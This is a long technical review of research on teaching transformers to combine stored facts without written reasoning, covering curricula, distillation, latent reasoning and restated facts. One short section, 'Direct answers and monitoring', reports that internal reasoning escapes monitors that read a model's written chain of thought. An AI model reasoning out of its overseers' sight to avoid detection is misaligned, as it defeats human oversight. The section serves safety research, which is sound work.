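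Abramov and colleagues added synthetic facts to the existing graph and trained models on these facts and their combinations until the models grokked. They report up to 95–100% accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but this figure doesn't cover all question types or all facts. Their detailed results list comparison and composition questions separately, as well as in-distribution and out-of-distribution facts. Accuracy was 7% on composition questions about out-of-distribution facts.

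Only composition needs a second lookup. "Were Marcus and Delia born in the same country?" is a comparison, and Wang and colleagues had already found that small transformers can learn to compare OOD facts. The 7% result is consistent with the coverage rule and is not evidence that adding real facts or denser data removes the limit on OOD second hops.

In an online discussion of the paper, Abramov and colleagues acknowledged that the method is not straightforward to apply. They had not tried it on chains of more than two facts, and they expected such chains to need much longer training or a higher ratio.

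### Training on false facts

A generator that must supply several new facts about every entity will soon run out of true ones. Abramov and colleagues argue that this may not matter. They report that even incorrect synthetic data can improve a model's ability to combine facts, because it forces the model to rely on the relations between facts instead of on memorized answers.

The experiments do not isolate the effect of falsehood, because they did not compare true and false additions of the same size. The improvement may come entirely from the higher ratio. The added facts may not all be false either, since the prompt for generating places asked for real locations. False facts would not harm composition itself. If the text says that Delia was born in Benton and that Marcus's friend was born in Benton, the two statements are consistent even if both are false, and a model can learn from them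 how the facts fit together. But this supports only the weaker claim that truth makes no difference, not the claim that falsehood helps.

Accuracy on two-hop questions is also a poor measure of how training affects the rest of the model's knowledge. Abramov and colleagues leave the risk of factual drift to future work. The most direct damage is that the model learns the false statement, and it spreads the error if it successfully combines that statement with other facts. In a graph where 20 facts lead to Delia, a false birthplace for her produces 20 false two-hop answers, which the model gives more reliably the better the training works.

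Training a model on facts about invented entities can damage its knowledge of real ones, even though the new facts don't contradict true ones. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes a model that learned in fine-tuning that "Bergadena", a made-up city-like name, is in Greece, and then made errors about real cities such as Milan. When the new entities had codes as names, such as "Loc_fcfb42", the model's knowledge of real cities did not suffer, even with many new facts. The study attributes the errors to interference between similar internal representations, which grows with the overlap between new and stored facts.

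Codes protect existing knowledge, but nobody has shown that practice in combining facts about codes carries over to people and cities. Freezing some of the parameters also protects stored facts, but in the same study it kept the model from learning new ones, which composed training requires. Self-distillation, which trains a model to stay close to its own earlier outputs, let the model learn the new task and the new facts while keeping the old ones. The study did not test two-hop questions, so the effect on composition is unknown.

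Any trainer who adds generated facts to a pretrained model should therefore test the model's knowledge of real facts before and after training. The test should cover true facts about the entities in the generated text and about similar entities that the text never mentions, since Milan did not appear in the statement about Bergadena. Generated statements about invented people are safer than false statements about real ones, because users are unlikely to ask about invented people, such as where Marcus Halloway's friend was born.

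## Ordering the examples from short chains to long ones

Most of the composed examples so far combine two facts. Longer chains need many more examples, but a trainer can reduce that number by teaching short chains first. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, using GPT-2-style models trained from scratch. To answer four-hop questions directly, a model needed 2 million training questions when all of them had four hops, but 232,000 when shorter ones came first.

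### Three stages for a four-hop question

Yao and colleagues invented 500 people and arranged them in five layers of 100. Each person has 20 relations, such as teacher or instructor, and each relation leads to a randomly chosen person in the next layer. Every question starts from one of the 100 people in the bottom layer. A two-hop example is "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The model has to give the name immediately. The training data also included a profile of each person, stating all 20 facts.

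For four-hop questions, the curriculum has three stages:

1. Two-hop questions only, for 10,000 steps.
2. Two-hop and three-hop questions, for 10,000 steps.
3. Two-hop, three-hop and four-hop questions, for 20,000 steps.

For three-hop questions, training stops after the second stage. Only the data change between stages, and all layers train throughout. Yao and colleagues compared the curriculum with a baseline trained only on the longest questions and with mixed training. Mixed training used the same questions as the curriculum for the same number of steps but included every length from the start.

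### How many questions each method needs

With 100 starting people and 20 relations, there are 100 × 20² = 40,000 two-hop questions, and each further hop multiplies the number by 20. Training on the base amount of 20,000 two-hop questions gave 99.9% accuracy on the two-hop test. For longer chains, Yao and colleagues tried 1 to 100 times as many questions and counted a task as learned at 80% accuracy.

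| | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|
| All possible questions | 800,000 | 16,000,000 |
| Needed without shorter questions | 200,000 (10 × base) | 2,000,000 (100 × base) |
| Share of all possible questions | 25% | 12.5% |
| Needed with the curriculum | 40,000 (2 × base) | 100,000 (5 × base) |
| Share of all possible questions | 5% | 0.625% |
| Shorter questions added | 32,000 two-hop | 32,000 two-hop and 100,000 three-hop |
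| Curriculum total | 72,000 | 232,000 |

The curriculum reduces the number of four-hop questions needed by a factor of 20. The total number of questions, including the shorter ones, falls by a factor of 8.6 for four hops and 2.8 for three. Yao and colleagues did not tune the number of shorter questions, so fewer might be enough. The numbers needed are also approximate, because the dataset sizes they tried were far apart. For instance, the four-hop baseline failed with 1 million questions and succeeded with 2 million.

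Mixed training helped much less:

| Questions of the longest type | Longest type only | Mixed | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 three-hop | 3.1% | 11.2% | 96.3% |
| 100,000 three-hop | 4.9% | 38.7% | 100% |
| 100,000 four-hop | 3.1% | 3.7% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 four-hop | 6.3% | 7.2% | 100% |

On a smaller graph with 10 relations, mixing did better. It needed the same budget as the curriculum for three-hop questions. For four-hop questions, it needed a budget of 40,000, compared with 20,000 for the curriculum and 80,000 for the baseline.

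The curriculum and the mixture differ in more than the order of the questions. If training draws questions in proportion to their number, then with 100,000 four-hop questions, two-hop questions make up about 38% of what the model sees in the four-hop curriculum and 14% in the corresponding mixture. The curriculum model sees each four-hop question half as often and still learns the task. The learning rate also restarts at every stage of the curriculum, and no control run separates the effect of these restarts from that of the order.

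### Why longer chains cost so much

A longer chain contains more facts and multiplies the number of relation sequences a question can use. With 20 relations, two hops allow 400 sequences and four hops allow 160,000. To find out whether the extra facts or the extra sequences matter more, Yao and colleagues kept the chains at four hops but restricted the relations allowed in the first two. With only one relation allowed in each of those two hops, the base amount of 20,000 questions was enough. The number of questions needed rose rapidly as they allowed more relations. They conclude that longer chains need more questions mainly because there are more relation combinations.

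The experiment may overstate this. If the first two relations never change, each starting person always leads to the same person two layers up. The model can store that link as a single fact, which shortens the chain.

Missing facts do not explain why long chains need so much training data. Each layer has 100 × 20 = 2,000 facts, so in a training set of 1 million four-hop questions each fact appears about 500 times in its position in the chain. The baseline still scored only 6.3% with this training set. Using every fact as a later hop in training may be necessary for long chains, but it is far from sufficient.

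### How the lookups build up

Yao and colleagues traced the lookups by activation patching. One layer at a time, they replaced the hidden state at the last position of a question with the state from another question that had a different bridge entity at one hop. They then measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In the four-hop baseline trained on 2 million questions, the first bridge entity mattered mainly in layer 1, the second in layers 2 and 3, and the third in higher layers.

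Repeating this on checkpoints saved during training showed that the lookups for all three bridge entities appeared together, at around step 17,000. In the curriculum model, they appeared one at a time. The first formed during the two-hop stage, the second during the three-hop stage and the third during the four-hop stage, each building on the ones below it.

This suggests why short questions help. Finding only the first bridge entity of a four-hop chain hardly improves a model's prediction of the answer, so training does little to develop that lookup. On a two-hop question, the same lookup is one of only two steps, so training develops it more readily.

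*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for a related task. The prompt gives k one-to-one mappings of N items, the model has to learn k hidden mappings, and the answer comes from applying the two kinds alternately. If all the training examples have full length, either the number of examples or the amount of computation must grow exponentially with k for a broad class of learning methods that can model gradient descent. If the chain length instead doubles at each stage of training, a number of examples proportional to k⁴N⁶, up to logarithmic factors, is enough.

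They prove the same guarantee for a mixture of all these lengths. In their model, a later layer receives almost no training signal until the layers below it work, so the model learns the short chains first anyway. They also trained a standard transformer on 100,000 examples with chain lengths of 1, 2 and 4. It learned the length-4 chains, but a model trained only on those did not.

Mixing may have done so little on the larger graph because the GPT-2 models had one output layer for all chain lengths, while the proof uses a specially designed transformer with a separate output layer for each length. The mixture may also have needed longer training. With 32,000 two-hop and 100,000 three-hop questions, mixed training reached only 38.7% on three hops, so a four-hop model trained on the same shorter questions probably had no reliable three-hop lookup to extend. Nobody has tested whether much longer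 training would close the gap. For a fixed training budget, the staged order is the better choice.

### Why longer chains need more layers

If each hop takes at least one layer, longer chains need deeper models. Yao and colleagues tested this on the smaller graph, giving each model as many questions as a 12-layer model had needed to succeed:

| Layers | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
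| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

A model exceeded 90% accuracy only if it had at least one more layer than the number of hops. Yao and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and they did not test whether more data could make up for having fewer layers.

They also prove a lower bound. For a transformer with L layers, H attention heads per layer and hidden states of d numbers with p bits each, answering k-hop questions requires

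L ≥ k ÷ (8pdH)

The proof assumes that the attention pattern does not depend on the starting person, although it may depend on the relations. The bound holds for some sets of relations but not all, and k can be at most the number of entities minus two.

The argument relies on word order. In "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", the relations come before the name, so the model processes them before it reaches the starting person. The last four tokens receive information about the relations only through attention, which can carry at most 4LpdH bits. For some sets of relations, k hops can produce at least 1.5^k different mappings from starting person to answer. Telling these mappings apart takes more than k ÷ 2 bits, which gives the bound.

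The bound describes how depth must grow when everything else stays fixed, but it is too loose to help choose a model size, so the table is the better guide. GPT-2 small, for example, has 12 heads and hidden states of 768 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the bound would not require a second layer until the chain exceeded a million hops.

Some tasks need fewer layers. Wang, Nichani and colleagues construct a transformer that solves their task with only log₂ k + 1 layers, or five for k = 16. Their prompt has a separate position for every item in every mapping, so the model can work out many partial chains in parallel and join them in pairs. A question about stored facts has only a few positions.

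Looping a model's layers also adds depth without adding parameters. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer looped transformer on a graph of 200 entities and 10 relations. Their curriculum added the next chain length only after the model reached 95% on held-out questions of the current length, while keeping all the earlier ones. With eight passes through the layers, the model learned chains of up to 16 hops. Without looping, the same four layers learned at most two or three hops.

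The looped models also needed no more questions for longer chains. Kohli and colleagues supplied 15,000 for every length, although each extra hop multiplies the number of possible questions by 10. A model that varied its number of passes took over 1.3 million steps to learn chains of up to four hops, then fewer than 8,000 steps for each additional hop up to 22. Kohli and colleagues did not train the looped models without a curriculum, so the results do not show how much the ordering contributed.

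Looping does help without a curriculum. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the three-hop task without one, using 2.5% to 25% of all possible questions. Models with more loops needed fewer distinct questions to learn the task.

Long chains also create a new shortcut. In an earlier version of the experiment by Kohli and colleagues, models seemed to handle 80 hops after training on 40, but activation patching showed that the models were using only the last few relations. If several people share a teacher, following "teacher" merges their chains, and after enough hops nearly every starting person leads to the same answer. Kohli and colleagues fixed this by making each relation one-to-one, so no two people shared a teacher. A trainer who can't do that should check how well the last few relations alone predict the answer.

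### What the test questions leave unseen

Yao and colleagues tested the curriculum on new questions, excluding any that contained a shorter training question. The training data included 32,000 of the 40,000 two-hop questions. Without the filter, about 80% of four-hop test questions would therefore have begun with a two-hop question whose answer the model had already seen, leaving it only two hops to work out.

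Yao and colleagues held out combinations of facts at random but did not hold out any individual facts. Even in the base budget, each second-hop fact appears in about 10 questions on average, so random sampling probably included them all. The results therefore belong to level II of the six levels of novelty, extended to longer chains.

The layered graph also makes the task easier because each fact always occupies the same position in a chain. A person in the second layer, for example, can only be the first bridge entity. In ordinary data, "Delia was born in Ashford" may be the second hop of one question and the third hop of another. A standard transformer might then need a copy of the fact in more than one group of layers, which this experiment does not test.

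### OOD facts and pretrained models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a short-to-long curriculum on OOD facts. The coverage rule gives little reason to expect such a curriculum to help a standard transformer with OOD second hops.

The closest studies changed the architecture rather than the order of the examples. Kohli and colleagues trained on two-hop questions without a curriculum and found, like Zhang and colleagues, that looping lets a model use out-of-distribution (OOD) facts. Fu and colleagues extended their two-graph test to three hops. On the graph without composed examples, a standard transformer and an ordinary looped one failed completely, but a looped model that also passed the embedding of its predicted token from one loop to the next had substantial success.

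No one seems to have tried such a curriculum on facts stored in a pretrained language model either. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained GPT-2 small, but only without a curriculum. On the larger graph, it needed 10 and 100 times the base budget, the same as the model trained from scratch.

A curriculum can help pretrained models when the facts are in the prompt. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, trained Qwen3-0.6B to give the next step of a proof directly. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps the model must search ahead to tell the right path from a wrong one. When the maximum lookahead was 256, the model reached 98% accuracy with a curriculum and about 45% without one, using the same amount of computation. When the maximum was 128 or less, both methods succeeded, but training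 without a curriculum took 1.25 to 2.27 times as much computation.

Training worked when the maximum lookahead rose by 8 or 16 at a time, but stalled before 256 with steps of 32 and 64. With steps of 1, it kept progressing but had reached only 145 when the runs with slightly larger steps had finished. A trainer working with stored facts has less choice of step size, since the smallest possible increase is one hop.

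Ordering examples from short chains to long ones may help only when the model answers directly, without written reasoning. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) took pretrained models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters and trained them on arithmetic and logic problems with written reasoning. Ordering the problems from easy to hard gave no consistent gain over random order, in either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In supervised training on written solutions, every intermediate step is a training target, so the model does not have to discover the whole chain from the final answer alone.

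## Training direct answers on the results of written reasoning

A model that can combine facts in writing can supply the answers for composed training examples. A trainer can let the model work out in writing where Marcus's friend was born, delete the reasoning, and train the model to answer "Ashford" immediately. This is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. Here the teacher is the model using written reasoning, and the student is the same model answering without it. The method works well on some tasks, but nearly all the evidence comes from arithmetic and from puzzles that state their facts in the prompt.

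### Generating and filtering the answers

For two-hop questions about stored facts, the procedure has six steps:

1. Train the model on the single facts until it recalls them reliably.
2. Generate two-hop questions, or collect them from users.
3. Let the model answer each question several times with written reasoning.
4. Keep the majority answer, and drop any question that has none.
5. Delete the reasoning, and train the model on each question followed directly by its answer.
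6. Test direct answers on fact pairs that none of the training questions combined.

The fourth step is a self-consistency filter. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) also used a filter that changes the input in a way that should not affect the answer, and drops the question if the answer changes. For a two-hop question, the trainer could change the wording.

Both filters work without the correct answers, but they can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. If the model has wrongly learned that Delia was born in Benton, all its samples will agree on Benton. Trainers can also check the reasoning itself. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that false intermediate facts make a wrong final answer more likely, and that favoring reasoning without them raises accuracy considerably. A trainer who can verify the bridge entity should therefore reject any chain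 that names the wrong friend, even if it ends in the right town.

If the trainer has all the facts in a table, joining two rows gives the answer with certainty, so the model does not need to reason. Distillation is mainly useful for facts the trainer has no list of, such as those a model learned in pretraining.

A trainer may need to split longer questions into shorter ones when generating labels. The small transformers in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) learned written reasoning only from two-hop examples, and they could not answer three-hop questions until the researchers split each one into two two-hop questions.

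### Distilling the answers in one step

Yu and colleagues applied the method to Llama-2-70B-chat on several tasks, including joining the last letters of given words and tracking a coin through a series of flips. For these two tasks, the teacher rewrote the question in more detail before answering. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the teacher used a chain of thought.

| Task | Direct answers before training | After training on the model's own direct answers | After training on the teacher's answers | Teacher |
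|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters | 30.0% | 69.5% | 98.0% | 44.5% |
| Coin flips | 56.1% | 54.5% | 75.7% | 77.2% |
| GSM8K | 7.6% | not reported | 7.1% | 52.8% |

The student can outperform its teacher because the filter removes many of the teacher's mistakes. Without the filter, accuracy on the letter task was 87.5%. More than half of the gain on that task also appeared when the model trained on its own filtered direct answers, so filtering and practice, not the teacher's extra step, produced much of the benefit.

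Distillation failed completely on GSM8K, which is the closest of these tasks to a two-hop question because the teacher works through a chain of intermediate results. The training set held 7,461 problems, and only 57% of the teacher's majority answers were correct. Wrong labels may explain part of the failure, but a student trained only on final answers must also learn the whole chain without examples of the intermediate steps.

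### Removing the reasoning a few tokens at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, let the student keep part of the chain while it learns. Their method, stepwise internalization, starts with a model that writes its full reasoning and then shortens the reasoning from the beginning. For the question about Marcus's friend, the text that the model has to produce might shrink like this:

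1. "Marcus's friend is Delia Crane. Delia Crane was born in Ashford. Answer: Ashford"
2. "Delia Crane was born in Ashford. Answer: Ashford"
3. "was born in Ashford. Answer: Ashford"
4. "Answer: Ashford"

The number of tokens removed grows in proportion to training time, at 8 tokens per pass over the data in most of the experiments. At each point, the loss is

loss = −log P(remaining reasoning and answer | question)

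Each removal changes the training target, which can destabilize training. Deng and colleagues therefore reset the optimizer to clear its gradient statistics from the previous target. They also removed one or more extra tokens about 2% of the time, so that the model trained on some examples of the next target before switching to it.

In tests on multiplying two 7-digit numbers, leaving out either the resets or the extra removals made accuracy drop to zero and never fully recover. Removing 16 tokens per pass also failed, and removing tokens from the end of the reasoning worked much worse than removing them from the beginning. Even with the complete method, accuracy briefly dropped to zero. With 9-digit numbers, two runs differed only in their random seed, but one solved the task and the other failed. A trainer should therefore track accuracy during removal, and restart with slower removal if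 it collapses and does not recover.

When training succeeds, the gains can be large:

| Task and model | Trained on answers only | Stepwise internalization | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| 9-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| GSM8K, GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GSM8K, Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

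On GSM8K, training on answers alone worked better here than it did for Yu and colleagues, perhaps because the training set had 378,000 problems, about 50 times as many.

*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) used an earlier method, which trained a separate model to predict the teacher's hidden states from the question. With GPT-2 Small, this method reached 97% on 4-digit multiplication but only 10% on 5-digit multiplication.

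Gradual removal may help less with two-hop questions. The written reasoning for a 9-digit multiplication is 246 tokens long and takes about 31 passes to remove, so the model takes on a little more internal work with each pass. A two-hop question has only one intermediate result. As long as the text names Delia, the model can look up her birthplace from her name. Once her name is gone, the model has to do the whole composition internally, with no smaller step in between.

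### Replacing the reasoning with hidden states

Another approach removes the words but keeps the extra computation. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, which feeds the model's last hidden state, called a continuous thought, back in as the next input instead of turning it into a token. Training begins with full written reasoning. At stage k, continuous thoughts replace the first k written steps, and the model trains only on the remaining text. In the last stage, the model produces a fixed number of continuous thoughts and then the answer.

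Hao and colleagues tested GPT-2 on GSM8K and two logic tasks, ProntoQA and ProsQA. The logic prompts state rules linking invented categories, such as "grimpus" and "rorpus", and the model has to find a path through them.

| Training method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Answers only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Stepwise internalization | 30.0% | 99.8% | 98.2% |
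| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's stages without continuous thoughts | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Continuous thoughts without stages | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |

The gain on ProsQA came almost entirely from removing the written reasoning in stages, since the model did nearly as well without continuous thoughts. On GSM8K, the continuous thoughts added 12.5 points. Without the stages, training with continuous thoughts worked no better than training on answers alone.

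Newer methods give the continuous thoughts more guidance. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes CODI, which trains a student model both to give the right answer and to match the hidden states of a teacher that reasons in words. *SIM-CoT* (2025) adds a training signal for each latent step, which makes training more stable.

*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a trade-off between reasoning in words and reasoning in hidden states. Each word commits the model to one path, which keeps the computation precise but makes an early mistake hard to recover from. A hidden state can keep several candidates open, which helps on search tasks such as ProsQA. A two-hop question about Marcus's friend has only one correct bridge, so there is little to search.

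Continuous thoughts could help with stored facts for a different reason. Each thought starts another run through all the layers, so the lower layers could look up Delia's birthplace after the model has identified her. Zhang and colleagues' looped transformer allows a second lookup in a similar way. But the extra runs make every answer slower, and the model is no longer answering directly in a single forward pass.

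### Why arithmetic and prompted facts are easier

Multiplication requires a model to store fewer facts than fact recall does, since there are only 100 products of two single digits. The 808,000 training problems use each product many times and in many positions, so a new problem combines well-practiced parts in a new way, much like an II question. The steps also depend less on one another. As *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* points out, a model can sometimes solve parts of an arithmetic problem in parallel, whereas it cannot look up Delia's birthplace before identifying Delia.

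The logic tasks are sequential, but the prompt contains every fact. Any layer can use attention to read a rule from the prompt, so the model does not need to have the rule stored in the right layer. Success on ProsQA is therefore weak evidence that distillation can store Delia's birthplace in a layer where the second hop can use it.

### Tests with facts held in the weights

Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) provide the closest positive evidence in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*. They used context distillation to teach Qwen3-32B new facts, such as the name of a company's new CEO. The teacher was the same model with a short story about the new fact in its prompt. The student usually saw only the question and learned to match the teacher's output probabilities. In one version, the teacher's outputs were final answers without reasoning.

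The training questions required the new fact as an intermediate step. For example, if the new CEO of McDonald's is Robert Sterling, a question might ask for the slogan of the company he leads. For comparison, Gao and colleagues trained another copy of the model the same way, but on questions that asked for the new facts directly. They tested both copies without written reasoning on multi-hop questions from two datasets. FictBio contains realistic changes that often involve invented people, and MQuAKE-CF contains false changes to real facts.

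| Test questions | Trained on single-fact questions | Trained on multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| FictBio, original questions | 88.7% | 93.8% |
| FictBio, two or three new facts | 62.5% | 71.9% |
| MQuAKE-CF, one to four changed facts | 36.0% | 89.0% |

Both models recalled nearly all of the new facts, so better recall of those facts does not explain the large gain on MQuAKE-CF. Part of the gain may come from forgetting fewer related old facts, which multi-hop questions often need. Accuracy on these old facts was 83% after multi-hop training and 61% after single-fact training.

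These results do not show that distillation works for new pairs of new facts. Most training questions joined a new fact to one the model already knew, and the new fact was never the last step, so in two-hop questions it was the first. Llama 3 8B could already answer some questions of this kind without any composed examples. The test questions were worded differently from the training questions, but the training questions may still have covered the same pairs of facts.

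The FictBio questions with two or three new facts are closest to the case of Marcus and Delia. The reported percentages imply only 32 such questions, so multi-hop training added three correct answers. The score of 62.5% after single-fact training is more surprising, because models answered at chance when Balesni, Korbak and Evans taught them two invented facts separately. A familiar real entity may have linked some of the facts, or one story may have stated several of them together, but the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

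Written reasoning still worked much better on these questions. The model trained on multi-hop questions with answers alone scored 99.0% on them when it could reason in writing. On MQuAKE-CF, direct answers scored 89.0% and written reasoning only 43.6%, because the model often wrote that a new fact contradicted one it had learned earlier and then used the earlier one. A trainer should therefore test both ways of answering after distillation, since a model trained on one can be less accurate with the other.

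The clearest evidence against this method comes from runs in which Balesni, Korbak and Evans varied Llama 3's training mixture. The accuracy of direct answers about held-out chains stayed at chance whether or not the mixture included examples of written reasoning. The full mixture contained the same 450 two-hop questions with written reasoning and with direct answers. All the labels were correct, so distilling direct answers from written reasoning on those questions could at best have reproduced the direct-answer examples already in the mixture. Removing the written-reasoning examples made written reasoning worse, so a trainer who needs both abilities should keep some of them.

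The model could also have labeled the 243 held-out questions, since it answered most of them correctly with written reasoning. Training on those labels would probably have produced correct direct answers. But the questions would then no longer have been held out, and the model could simply have memorized that Russ's spouse was born in Showing.

### Distilled answers are composed examples

Once the trainer deletes the reasoning, a distilled example is a question about Marcus's friend followed by "Ashford", the same form as any other composed example. Training on it has the same effect whether the label came from a person, a table or the model, so the limits on coverage should apply too. If no distilled question uses Delia's birthplace as a second hop, training does not push a standard transformer to store that fact in its upper layers.

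Removing the written reasoning gradually (stepwise internalization) or replacing it with continuous thoughts changes how training proceeds, so either method might produce a more general way of combining facts. But while the reasoning still names Delia, the lower layers can supply her birthplace. Stepwise internalization forces the upper layers to learn her birthplace only after her name is removed, and only for the facts in those training examples. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested either method on out-of-distribution second hops with facts stored in the weights.

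### The cost of covering every pair

If distillation does not generalize to new pairs, the training data has to include every pair that matters. Suppose there are 500 entities with 10 facts each, or 5,000 single facts, and every fact leads to another entity in the set. Each fact can then be followed by any of the 10 facts about the entity it leads to, which gives 5,000 × 10 = 50,000 two-hop chains and 50,000 × 10 = 500,000 three-hop chains.

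| | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Chains | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Written answers to generate, at 10 per question | 500,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Training examples, at 30 wordings per question | 1,500,000 | 15,000,000 |
| Average number of answers affected when one fact changes | 20 | 300 |

Storing the answers takes few parameters at this scale. Identifying one of 500 entities takes about 9 bits, so at 2 bits per parameter, the two-hop answers would take about 225,000 parameters and the three-hop answers about 2.2 million. With 5 million facts and still 10 per entity, they would take about 470 million and 4.7 billion. Keeping the answers up to date is harder, because each changed fact requires new labels for every chain that contains it.

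Relying on generalization would save less than it seems because the facts are so sparse. Using every fact once as a second hop takes at least 5,000 questions, and small transformers have usually needed more. Slow generalization starts at a composed-to-single ratio of about 3.6, which would take 18,000 questions, or 36% of all pairs. A ratio of 7.2 would take 36,000, or 72%. The savings could be larger for three hops. Yao and colleagues needed only 5% of all three-hop questions when training started with shorter ones, and the same share here would be 25,000.

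A trainer also doesn't need to cover every pair if users ask about only a few. The method needs questions but no answers, so the trainer can collect real questions and distill only those.

### Direct answers and monitoring

Balesni, Korbak and Evans study direct answering because people or other models can monitor written reasoning for signs of harmful plans, but cannot easily read reasoning inside the model. If a model could not combine even two facts internally, it would probably have to write out the longer reasoning needed to cause serious harm. They caution that two-hop questions are only a toy model of such reasoning, and recommend testing directly whether monitors catch agents that attempt harmful tasks.

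## Restating single facts in the form the second step uses

Under the coverage rule, a standard transformer can use "Delia was born in Ashford" as a second hop only if a composed training example has used the fact that way. Venuto and Venuto found an exception by restating each single fact with a placeholder in front, which put the fact in the position of the second hop in a two-hop question. Their model then learned to answer OO questions, in which neither fact had appeared in a composed training example. The model still needed composed examples about other facts, and the clearest results come from a small artificial graph.

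### One fact in two forms

The table shows the same fact in both forms, next to a two-hop question that needs it.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact, ordinary form | Delia | birthplace | | Ashford |
| Single fact, restated | placeholder | Delia | birthplace | Ashford |
| Two-hop question | Marcus | friend | birthplace | Ashford |

In the two-hop question, the model works out at position 2 that Marcus's friend is Delia, then has to combine this with "birthplace" at position 3. The restated fact puts "Delia" and "birthplace" in those same positions, which the ordinary form never does. The positions matter because GPT-2 adds a separate learned vector for each one, so it can process the same two words differently when they move. The placeholder in the restated fact carries no information, and the model isn't trained to predict it.

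Venuto and Venuto trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style model from scratch on 200 entities and 20 relations. Each entity has one fact per relation, which makes 4,000 single facts, 95% of them ID and 5% OOD. Training included 12.6 composed examples per ID fact, or about 48,000 in total, which is two thirds of all possible II questions. The restated facts added only 4,000 examples, about 8% more.

Accuracy on OO questions stayed near zero without the restated facts, but with them it rose after a long grokking delay and eventually reached 100%. Venuto and Venuto did not report accuracy on IO and OI questions separately, but a model that answers every OO question must be able to use OOD facts as second hops.

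To restate a fact, the trainer needs only the fact itself. A composed example about Delia's birthplace also requires a fact that leads to Delia, and it becomes false if Marcus's friend is no longer Delia. However, restating is not the most efficient way to cover the 200 OOD facts in this graph, since one composed example for each would meet the coverage rule's minimum.

### What the method depends on

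Venuto and Venuto removed parts of the training data one at a time. They also repeated most of the tests on the larger graph from earlier studies, which has 2,000 entities and 200 relations. The table gives the results on OO questions.

| Training data | 200 entities | 2,000 entities |
|---|---|---|
| All facts restated | Complete success | Late and incomplete rise |
| Only OOD facts restated | Failure | Failure |
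| All ID facts and some OOD facts restated | Partial success | Failure |
| All facts restated, but no composed examples | Failure, also on II questions | Not tested |

Restating only the OOD facts fails, which fits the diagnosis by Zhang and colleagues. Moving a fact to the right position is not enough because the restated form still names Delia. The lower layers can therefore look up Ashford, and the upper layers do not have to store it.

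Venuto and Venuto suspect that the restated ID facts connect the composed examples to the new form. One possible mechanism is that the composed examples have already put the ID facts in the upper layers, and the model learns to use those copies when it answers restated ID facts. It may then treat all restated facts the same way and store the OOD facts in the upper layers too. Nobody has looked inside the model to check. Repeating Zhang and colleagues' attention-blocking test on restated facts would show which layers retrieve them.

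The placeholder stays in the same position in all of these tests, so the gain might come from the matching position, as Venuto and Venuto intended, or from training on every fact in a second format of any kind. Testing the format "Delia, placeholder, birthplace" would help distinguish these explanations, because it adds a second format without putting Delia at position 2.

The partial success on the small graph suggests that each OOD fact needs its own restatement. Confirming this would require scoring questions about restated and unrestated OOD facts separately, which Venuto and Venuto did not do. If the success is limited to restated facts, a weaker version of the coverage rule still holds, in which every fact must appear in the second-hop position but not necessarily in a composed example.

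Venuto and Venuto trained for the same number of steps on the larger graph as on the small one. On the larger graph, accuracy on OO questions began to rise much later and had not reached 100% when training stopped. They expect longer training to close the gap, but they lacked the computing power to test this. When they restated only some of the OOD facts, the model failed completely, though here too, longer training might have helped.

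Low density, rather than size, may be the main difficulty with the larger graph. Each of its entities has only 20 of the 200 relations, so a given pair of relations, such as friend and then birthplace, occurs in about 20 possible questions, compared with 200 in the small graph. Because the graphs differ in both size and density, comparing them can't show which difference slows learning.

### Mapping each bridge entity to itself

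Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, tried to train models without any composed examples. For each bridge entity, they added an example whose input and answer are the same, such as "Delia" followed by "Delia". They call this an identity bridge.

The rationale is that the model learns Delia as an answer from the fact about Marcus's friend, and as an input from the fact about her birthplace. Neither fact requires the model to treat the answer and the input as the same person. Lin and colleagues tested this by replacing Delia in "Delia, birthplace" with the hidden state that a fact like "Marcus, friend" produced. A model trained without identity bridges could not produce Ashford from this state when the facts had never appeared in a composed example.

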